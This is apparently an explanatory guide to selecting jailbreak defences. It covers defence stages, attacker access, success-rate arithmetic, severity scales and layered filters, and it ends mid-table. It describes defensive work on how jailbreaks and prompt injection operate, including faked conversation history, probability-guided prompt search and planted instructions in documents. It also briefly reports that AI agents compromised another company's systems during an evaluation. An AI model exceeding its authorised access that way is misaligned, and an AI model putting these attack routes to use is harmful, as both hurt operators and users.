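# Choosing jailbreak defences for public APIs, open-weight models, internal red-teaming, and healthcare and finance systems

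## What jailbreaks are and where defences can be placed

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud, and the companies that offer them usually add filters around the model. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what these safeguards should prevent. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes jailbreaks with data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, but those two attacks change a model through its training, while a jailbreak only requires the attacker to send text.

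*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example of a jailbreak, in which a model refuses to say which tools would cut down a stop sign but answers when the user rewords the request. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a test. An attacker transforms a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse into a second prompt. A human or automated judge then compares the model's answer with the intent of the first prompt, because the second may look innocent.

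Prompt injection is a different attack that is often confused with jailbreaking. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a customer record, to redirect the model against its user or its operator (the organisation that runs the model in a product or service). For example, a product review might contain a line telling a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. If the bot obeys, the shop has lost control of it, even though nobody has obtained anything dangerous. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, also use a support bot that recommends a competitor to separate the two terms. They distinguish a jailbreak by its goal and its target, the model's own safety training. Injection is distinguished by its mechanism, the model's failure to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted text.

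Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap, since hidden text can itself carry a jailbreak. Usage of the terms also varies. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls prompt injection "direct" when the user types the overriding instructions and "indirect" when a third party plants them. For a defender, the practical difference is who is attacking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the jailbreaker as typically the user, whereas under indirect injection the user is often the victim. Banning the user's account therefore helps against jailbreaks, but after an indirect injection it often punishes the victim.

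### One request and seven stages

Suppose a user of a public chatbot uses a jailbreak to ask for instructions for making mustard gas. A full defence gives the operators seven places to stop the request or at least notice it.

| Stage | Information available | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Identity, payment details, past conduct | The service where the user has an account |
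| Upstream filter | The input, sometimes earlier messages | The model's provider; an operator can add its own |
| System prompt | None of its own: it is fixed text that accompanies the request | The operator, within the provider's rules |
| Aligned model | The whole conversation, the system prompt, any documents | Whoever trains the model |
| Output filter | The draft answer, usually with the request | The provider; an operator can add its own |
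| Delivery | The final answer, or the action the model proposes | Whoever builds the application |
| Logging and audit | Stored exchanges across users and weeks | The provider and the operator, each for its own traffic |

The account check uses information about who is sending a request, before the request itself is examined. At this point the provider can verify identities, limit the number of requests or treat some customers more strictly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter threshold for refusing requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. The account check does not stop a new user with a clean record or a banned user with a second account.

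The upstream filter checks the input before the model answers. It may be a list of rules or a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports on classifiers that Anthropic built from written rules, which allow questions about mustard but block questions about mustard gas. The filter would stop a harmful request that is worded plainly, but the request gets through if the wording hides the topic or if the user spreads it over several messages that each look harmless.

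The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, is then added to the request. Damianakis and Psounis summarise how vendors rank the texts a model receives. The trainer's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's and the developer's instructions, then the user's message. Retrieved documents and web pages have no authority. But the model receives all of this as one stream of text, and they cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data. A system prompt that forbids discussing weapons may therefore make a bad answer less likely, but it cannot rule one out.

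The next place for a defence is the model itself, which alignment training teaches to refuse harmful requests. Only a defender with access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can change it. The same access lets a defender monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. OpenAI added classifiers that do this for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor.

If the model complies, the output filter can still check the draft answer. This check is useful because a disguised request often produces a plain answer. The filter misses answers that are themselves disguised, or that reveal forbidden content in pieces that each look harmless. NIST adds that detection systems can also be attacked, and that they may fail when the model they monitor does.

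In a chatbot, delivery means showing text to the user. Defenders can make some attacks harder at this stage by withholding token probabilities, the model's numerical scores for each possible next word. In an agent, which is a model that can do things like send emails or move money, delivery means taking the action. NIST describes systems whose designers assume that the model will sometimes produce malicious output, and so restrict its access to data and tools. The usual failure at this stage is giving an agent wider permissions than its task needs.

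Downstream audit covers logging, sampling and human review after the event, and it is useful only if someone reads the logs. Reviewers can find patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as one customer probing the same subject for a week, and their findings feed back into the account check as bans or tighter limits. Audit happens too late to stop the mustard gas instructions from reaching the customer.

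Academic work concentrates on the middle of this chain. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five types (input filters, system prompts, fine-tuning, intervention during generation, and output filters), which leave out accounts and audits. Published results may cover only one stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports jailbreak tests of the main model without its production classifiers, so the results understate the protection of the whole service.

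### Why a model that can refuse still complies

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and later work still builds on them. One is that a model's training aims compete. Developers reward a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying harmless, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict strongly with the first two. To check that this conflict explained the success of one of their attacks, they reversed the instructions that discouraged refusal. The reversed version produced no forbidden answers to any prompt in the set.

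The other explanation, called mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns languages, notations and formats from an enormous body of text, while its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. A request can therefore take a form that the model understands but that no refusal example resembled. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about current training methods and hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination, because the combination is less similar to anything in the safety data.

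In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested attacks built on these two ideas against models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and the attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts evaluated. Those models are now out of date. The explanation has held up better, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and considers the specific reasons for failure poorly understood.

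Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not solve the problem, because a larger model has the same conflict between its aims and may gain abilities faster than its safety training covers them. Better training does help, though it does not make a model refuse every time. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company credits new robustness techniques. Some of that gap may reflect how the prompts were chosen. OpenAI says that the prompts in its system card's fixed test set came from attacks on earlier models, which lowers those models' scores.

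Filters can have the same gap in coverage. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because an attacker can otherwise exploit an ability that the model has and the safeguard lacks. A small guard model in front of a very capable one has this weakness.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Three measures are common in the literature on defences. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a defence blocks. Over-refusal is the refusal or blocking of legitimate requests, whether by the model or by a filter. Communications of the ACM gives the example of physics students whose questions about nuclear matters are blocked.

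In a hypothetical test with 200 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones, the tester attacks each harmful request once and gets a harmful answer to 10, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 10/200, or 5%, at one attempt. The filters block 8 of the legitimate requests, a false positive rate of 0.8%, and the model declines another 22. The over-refusal rate of the whole system is therefore 30/1,000, or 3%. At that rate, a service with a million legitimate requests a day would turn away 30,000.

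Attack success rate (ASR) alone can make a useless system look excellent, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a defence that always returns safe but uninformative text will score as robust. They also define a defence success rate, which is the relative fall in ASR once the defence is in place. A drop from 40% to 10% and a drop from 4% to 1% both give 75%, so this rate doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. ASR also depends on how success is judged. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, and a stricter standard would have given a lower rate for the same attacks.

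The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. If every attempt on a request succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the ASR after *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the 5% in the example grows quickly. But it stays at 5% if the 10 successes came from 10 requests that always get through and the other 190 never do.

| Attempts per request | ASR if each attempt has an independent 5% chance | ASR if the same 10 requests always succeed and the rest never do |
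|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |

These two systems would look the same in a one-attempt test. Real systems probably fall between them, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula. OpenAI's system card therefore reports some jailbreak results over *n* attempts, where the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Its headline figure for indirect prompt injection, 99.79%, is instead an average per query. If each query had an independent 0.21% chance of failure, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

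Some studies report the success rate per attempt rather than per request, which gives a much lower figure. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public prompt-injection contests achieved their objective, but this is weak evidence of how well a defence holds up against someone who can keep trying. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve. Because repeated attempts give attackers more chances to succeed, account checks and audits also belong in a jailbreak defence. They don't make the model refuse, but a query limit or a quick ban keeps the number of attempts, *n*, small.

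### Four settings

**Public APIs.** An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software send requests to a model over the internet. The attacker may be anyone who can open an account, and usually sees only inputs and outputs. The provider controls all seven stages of its own service. A company that builds a product on the API is also a defender. It controls its own accounts, system prompt, filters, permissions and logs, but it cannot retrain the model. Some companies also use a proxy that checks all traffic between their employees and an outside model.

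Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer controls its training but very little after its release. An operator who runs the model for customers can set up defences at every stage, including retraining, and those customers may have no more access than users of a public API. An attacker who downloads the weights is harder to defend against, because no defender controls any stage of the system they run. They can delete any filter that came with the model and fine-tune away its refusals.

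**Internal red-teaming.** Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The attackers are employees, contractors or automated tools working for the defender, who owns the system and can switch its stages on and off to see which one stopped an attack. Switching stages off needs care. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the compromise.

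**Healthcare and finance.** A hospital or bank typically buys access to a model and connects it to records, payments or advice. Its attackers may include a customer attempting fraud, an employee looking for data outside their job, or an outsider who plants instructions in a referral letter or an invoice. The institution often knows its users well and controls the account check, the system prompt, its own filters, the model's permissions and the audit. The supplier controls alignment training unless the institution runs an open-weight model. Staff routinely ask legitimate questions about lethal doses or money laundering, and a filter tuned for the general public will block many of them.

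## Step one: establish the attacker's access and the cost of a success

Operators can't sensibly compare defences until they have decided who might attack the system, what those people can do to it and how much harm a successful attack would do. A short list of blocked words may be enough for a shop's support bot whose worst failure is an embarrassing answer, but it gives no protection to a developer who publishes a model's weights.

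### Six levels of access

Researchers usually describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some control or information, and white-box access gives the attacker the weights and the ability to inspect the model's internals. For choosing defences, it helps to divide these levels further and to add insiders, who may not have access to the weights.

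| Access | Attacks that become possible | Defences that stop counting |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out (black-box) | Rewording, disguise, gradual approaches over several messages, repeated attempts | None outright, though a filter that reads one message at a time misses gradual approaches |
| System prompt or earlier turns (grey-box) | Standing instructions that favour compliance; invented earlier answers in which the model has already complied | The system prompt; any check that assumes the conversation history is genuine |
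| Token probabilities (grey-box) | Automated search that improves a prompt step by step | Refusals that give the attacker no clue about what to change |
| A fine-tuning service (grey-box) | Training that weakens the model's refusals | Alignment training |
| The weights (white-box) | Removal of refusals; changes to internal activity; unlimited private attempts | Every stage outside the model, and alignment training too |
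| Authority over the filters (insider) | Plain requests, sent after switching off a filter or exempting an account | Any filter, account check or log that the insider can change |

MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, describes single-message jailbreaks as one of the most practical and persistent ways to attack deployed models, since they require only the public prompt interface. Some attackers have even less access. Someone who hides instructions in an invoice can send text to a bank's model but may never see how the model responds, which makes the attack hard to improve by trial and error. The bank loses that advantage if the attacker can open an ordinary account and practise there.

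A developer who uses a model through an API normally writes the system prompt and sends the conversation so far with each new message, so an attacker with the same access can make up earlier turns. *Explained* (Kumari, 2026) describes attacks that fill the model's context with fabricated examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Users of a finished product shouldn't be able to do this, but they can if the product accepts the conversation history from their browser instead of keeping its own copy. Operators should check for this before they buy another filter.

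An attacker who sees only a written refusal learns only that the attempt failed. Token probabilities can also show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding, so a program can keep the small changes that help and discard the rest. If attackers can see these probabilities, tests in which attackers saw only text will underestimate how often attacks succeed.

A fine-tuning service trains a private copy of the model on examples that the customer supplies. If those examples weaken the model's refusals, the provider has to rely on its filters and on checks of the training data. An attacker who has the weights can also run the model without the filters. This matters even to operators who offer an open-weight model only through their own filters, because customers with black-box access to the service can download the same model and practise attacks on it. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes,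 and the limits of AI safeguards* also describes jailbreaks, found by researchers on small open-weight models, that then worked on frontier systems, the most capable models available.

An insider who can lower a filter's threshold doesn't need a clever prompt to get past it, although the model itself may still refuse. Filters protect against this person only if a second employee has to approve changes, and logs help only if the insider can't edit them.

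Most systems face attackers at several of these levels. Operators should plan for the highest level a plausible attacker could reach, even if nearly all their users can only type prompts.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's access is what they can do to a system, which is separate from what they know about it. A former engineer may remember every filter rule but have only a customer's account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has complete access to it but may have no idea how it works.

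Security practitioners assume that the attacker knows the design. The principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, as long as the key remains secret. A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. Jailbreak defences have nothing quite like a key, so a leak of the design can do more lasting damage.

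Designs leak through employees who change jobs and documentation that suppliers publish, and attackers can map a filter by watching what it blocks. Some providers also disclose a lot on purpose. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and has posted a detailed list of the cyber requests that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model should and shouldn't block.

The assumption matters most in testing. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence. If testers have tried only generic attacks on a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) for adaptive attacks is unknown and probably higher.

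An operator can reasonably assume that attackers know less about the defences when a successful attack would do little harm and attackers have few chances to learn. For example, staff have little reason to study the filters of an office assistant that only books meeting rooms, and a wrong booking is easy to cancel. An operator can also delay attackers somewhat by keeping private any detail that changes faster than outsiders can work it out, such as the exact score at which a filter sends an exchange to a human reviewer. The operator should still run at least one test in which the attackers know the private details, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the protection depends on keeping them secret.

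### What the attack costs the attacker

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a single technique that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

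The last figure is a lower bound for one search method that used a deliberately basic set of attacks, so it doesn't show that the two models are secure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, from AI Frontiers, reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team has broken every frontier model it tested, although better safeguards have made the work much harder. The useful question for a defender is therefore how much money, time and skill an attack takes.

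Expertise made a large difference in FAR.AI's test. On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. But an attacker can buy expertise. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot service that sells jailbroken access to Grok by subscription. It advertises to criminals on the open web and has a public page with five price tiers. An operator who expects only unskilled users may still face skilled attacks.

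The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on their budget and on how quickly the defender reacts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten of them would succeed at least once about 13% of the time against Astra and 44% of the time against Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse did weaken under sustained pressure.

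Bans make repeated attempts harder. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the provider closes an account after ten failures. Each account then gives the attacker a 9.6% chance of success, so they need between ten and eleven accounts on average. Opening that many is a small nuisance if each account requires only an email address, but slow and expensive if each requires a verified company. An employee has only one account and could lose their job, which deters many people but not someone who has already decided to leave.

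Providers can also estimate an attacker's skill from their behaviour. Anthropic gives accounts a score called ARiES, which combines the threat from the user, the model's contribution to the harm and the observed or potential impact. The threat part covers the user's intent, technical sophistication, tools and efforts to avoid detection. Such a score can help a provider decide whom to ban or investigate, but it comes too late to help choose the initial defences.

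Finally, FAR.AI points out that a request one model refuses may succeed on another, so an attacker who wants help with malware will tend to use whichever capable model is easiest to break. This limits how much harm a single careful provider can prevent. It also makes a bank's assistant a less likely target for criminals seeking malware, even if it could write malware when jailbroken, because they have easier ways to get it.

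That reassurance does not apply when the attacker wants something that only the bank has. No other model can reveal the bank's customer records or approve its payments. An attacker who plants instructions in the bank's incoming documents also cannot choose which model reads them. The bank chooses the model, and its choice greatly affects how often such attacks succeed. In Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, iAfrica reports, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

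### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

The other half of the estimate is the damage a successful jailbreak would do. Until 2026 the industry had no common way to grade jailbreaks. This became awkward in June, when the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. That month CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called for an official process to assess the severity of a jailbreak and match the response to it. Quartz (2026) reported soon after that Anthropic was working on a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

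Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Both schemes score a jailbreak on four points.

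| What the scorer judges | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | The Forum's framework, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 ends the scoring. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0 means no improvement on existing tools. 3 means attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
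| Breadth, or scope | 0 if the technique works on a single vulnerability; higher if it works on more tasks or targets | 0 for one specific action or target. 3 if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Higher if turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | 0 if a skilled person must steer it. 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
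| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; full score if it is public | 0 if finding it takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure. 3 if anyone can look it up |

Anthropic separates expertise in hacking from skill with language models. Capability gain concerns hacking expertise. A jailbreak scores higher if its output helps experienced attackers as well as beginners, and lower if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expert judgement to pick it out. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, and the scorer assumes that the attacker already has the recipe for the jailbreak. A jailbreak can therefore be hard to use and still greatly help an experienced attacker.

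The scorer adds the four scores to get a level on the CJS scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the lowest and highest levels. A harmless example of SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials, while a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4.

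Adding the scores is a weak point because a point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for capability gain, so a narrow jailbreak with very dangerous results can get a moderate total. To compensate, Anthropic treats the total as a minimum. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse when combined with another known flaw, but they can never lower it. This protects against underrating but leaves no way to correct a score that is too high.

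The Forum groups capability gain and scope as severity, and the two "ease" scores as likelihood, then combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware describes capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't be rated highly just because it is easy to find and use. Version 1.0 is a draft open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The definitions in the table may change, so it's worth checking for a revised version before using the framework after that date.

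### Why the same jailbreak can become less severe

Both schemes compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time of scoring. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Suppose a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell at a time when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large, so the scorer would have gone on to score the other three axes. If the jailbreak helped find only this flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth, and the total might have understated the danger. Reviewers could then have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to do so.

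Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to find the same flaw today. The model does exactly the same thing as in the first case, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. The scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is.

The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, not the total damage the attacker could do. A company that never updated Log4j could still suffer a disastrous attack today, but the attacker wouldn't need a jailbroken model to carry it out. A jailbreak that unlocked nothing beyond existing tools in one model may also rate higher in the next, if the new model is far ahead of those tools. A severity rating should therefore include the date and the model's name, and an operator should ask for a new rating after an upgrade.

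Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the filters. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't. It considers it low-risk to search for flaws that other tools can already find, but the filters still block a large fraction of those requests as a safety margin.

### What the cyber scales leave out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every Forum member names advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its own safety framework, so cyber misuse was a natural place to start. But most operators have other concerns.

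A patient might persuade a pharmacy's assistant to approve ten times the correct dose of a medicine, or a bank customer might get an assistant to display a stranger's account record. Both jailbreaks would probably score at or near zero for capability gain, because neither gives the attacker a hacking ability beyond what existing tools offer. The patient could still die, and the bank would still have leaked the record. Tom's Hardware notes the Forum's warning that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful. A zero score means that the platform should handle the problem through its usual policies and standard security ratings.

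Other scales cover different content but don't fill this gap. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) presents a scheme from the security company 0DIN that includes illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. The scheme measures how much prohibited content a model produces in each category on a scale from 0 to 100, then combines the results into a score from 0 to 10. It would not capture a wrong dose of a lawful medicine, which contains no prohibited content.

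Microsoft's approach is more useful to most operators. Kumari reports that the company recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, rather than by the technique alone. An operator following this advice would start with what the model can access. A jailbroken chatbot with no access to records or payments can do damage only through what it writes.

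It also helps to separate harms that grow with each success from harms that a single success can cause in full. If a shop faces 10,000 attempts a year to get wrongful refunds, 2% of them succeed and each success costs $50, the shop loses $10,000 a year, and halving the success rate saves $5,000. With instructions for a weapon, one success can be enough, because the first person to obtain them can copy them for everyone else. The relevant figure is then the chance that anyone ever succeeds, and halving the success rate per attempt may barely reduce it if attackers can keep trying.

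### Five questions to answer in writing

The answers below are for an imaginary online shop. Its support assistant reads product reviews, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $50.

1. Who might attack the system, and which level of access could each of them reach? Customers can send and read text. Reviewers can plant text but can't see how the assistant responds unless they are also customers. Two employees can change the filters.

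2. Which defences would fail if the attacker knew how they worked? The shop's filter blocks a list of phrases, and any customer can find out by experiment which ones. The limit on refunds would hold even if the shop printed it on its home page.

3. How many attempts could each attacker make before someone noticed, and what would a ban or a dismissal cost them? Opening a new account takes a minute, so a ban costs a customer almost nothing. The shop can raise the price by allowing refunds only on orders that the customer has paid for.

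4. Could the attacker get the same result from another model or tool? For a phishing email, yes, and probably with less trouble. For the shop's money or its customers' addresses, no, so the shop should spend most of its effort there.

5. What is the worst result of a single success, who would suffer it, and could anyone undo it? A wrongful refund costs the shop $50, and it can absorb a good many of those. It can't take back a customer's home address after the assistant has given it to a violent former partner. The shop should therefore make the order system return only the orders of the customer who has logged in, whatever the assistant asks for.

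## Step two: work out what each added layer buys

Most large providers put several defences around a model, so that an attack that gets past one may still fail against another. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power plants, which need surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable normal operation. An operator with a limited budget needs to know how many more attacks an extra layer would stop and how many legitimate users it would turn away. Testing the layer on its own isn't enough, because that doesn't show whether it catches the attacks that the existing layers miss.

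### The arithmetic of several layers

A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through. If two layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get past both is the product of their miss rates, so two layers that each miss 10% miss 1% together. If they miss the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing. The combined miss rate can therefore be as high as the better layer's miss rate alone.

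False positives increase as layers are added, because any one layer can block a legitimate request by mistake. In the table below, each layer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests.

| Number of layers | Attacks that pass them all, if the layers fail independently | Attacks that pass them all, if the layers share every blind spot | Legitimate requests blocked, if the layers make mistakes independently |
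|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10% | 7.8% |

Real layers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of attacks that passes both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

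where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, the result is 1% + 0.4 × 9%, or 4.6%. That is more than four times what independence would give, but the second layer has still stopped over half of the attacks that got past the first.

An operator can apply this without estimating ρ by collecting the attacks that beat the current defences and running the new layer on those. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 test attacks get through today, and a vendor offers a filter that caught 90% of attacks in the vendor's own tests. If the filter catches only 40 of those 100, it will reduce the operator's miss rate from 10% to 6%.

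### Why a less accurate layer can add more

Layers that work in different ways are more likely to fail on different inputs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for checks on an agent's actions, such as a command to delete a database. The test set had 560 actions that the checks should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

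The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the roughly 1.4% expected if they failed independently. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if they failed independently. Adding a second judge to the first therefore halved the misses, while adding the rules cut them by almost nine-tenths, even though the rules alone missed more than the second judge.

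Improving a layer can also waste money. Yang added a pack of rules about cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth. But any three of the four judges already caught everything the new rules caught, so the stack as a whole didn't improve. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions by itself, but it blocked two or three that each panel of three judges had missed.

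These figures overstate how well fixed rules work, because the rules' developers had tuned them on part of the test set and patched them after seeing some of the rest. The rules missed 52.9% on a third collection, which covered a kind of system they didn't target. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, and Yang warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to avoid every pattern. The result supports mixing different kinds of layer, but it doesn't show that a rule list will keep working against an informed attacker.

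Operators should also decide in advance what counts as a catch. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether those counted as caught. Actions sent to a reviewer should count only if a person will look at them before the agent carries them out.

### Three combinations and what they cost

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is the broadest comparison of combined jailbreak defences. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences at three stages: guards on the input, changes to the input (such as adding a reminder to behave safely), and guards on the output. Testing every combination against every attack would have been impractical, so Luo and Han narrowed down the combinations in four steps.

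1. They grouped similar attacks, gave every attack in a group the same number of attempts, and tried them on six models without added defences. Five effective attacks went on to represent the rest. Luo and Han dropped the attacks that ask a model to play a character without rules, because on newer models these worked less well than simply asking.
2. They measured how much each defence, or group of defences at one stage, worsened the answers to normal questions. The options that did the least damage went through.
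3. They ran the five attacks against the remaining options and picked the best at each stage for security, answer quality and memory use.
4. They joined the chosen options across stages, and again compared answer quality, attack success and delay.

Each attack had a limit of between 5 and 80 attempts per harmful request, and counted as successful if any attempt worked. Without added defences, the five attacks succeeded on 91% to 100% of the 100 test requests against the two models used to compare security. Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences, depending on what the operator values most.

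| Priority | Layers | Average cut in attack success rate (ASR) | Change in answer quality | Total size of the added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | +2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s |
| Low memory use | Two smaller input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

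Parameters are a model's weights, so the size column shows roughly how much hardware the defences need. Answer quality is how often a judging model prefers the defended model's answers to a reference model's, after correcting for length. The light option adds no delay on average, probably because the model doesn't have to answer requests blocked at the input.

In the table, the light option leaves 13.3% of the original attack success, the middle one 5.4% and the heaviest 2.6%. Moving from the middle option to the heaviest roughly halves what remains, but it makes every user wait about 1.7 seconds longer. That delay might be acceptable for a hospital checking prescriptions, but it probably isn't for a shop's customer chat.

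The light option is cheaper, but it loses slightly more answer quality than either of the larger combinations. The choice of guards matters here as much as their number. The light option's larger guard, WildGuard, reduces answer quality by 9.6% when used alone on inputs, while Prompt Guard 2, a very small model from Meta, reduces it by 0.8%.

### Checking whether the layers fail independently

Luo and Han's results allow a rough check of how independent the layers are. In the middle option, the two input guards alone cut ASR by 82.3%, leaving 17.7%, and the two output guards alone cut it by 83.7%, leaving 16.3%. If the two stages failed independently, together they would leave 17.7% × 16.3%, or about 2.9%. The measured remainder is 5.4%, nearly twice as much but still far below the 16.3% left by the output guards alone.

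This is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks and two models. Results for one of the models, an older open-weight model called Vicuna, differ considerably between attacks.

| Attack | ASR without added defences | Input guards only | Output guards only | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the request inside a harmless-looking task (36 attempts) | 100% | 19% | 56% | 10.6% | 20% |
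| Uses another language model to reword the request (80 attempts) | 91% | 48% | 11% | 5.8% | 4% |

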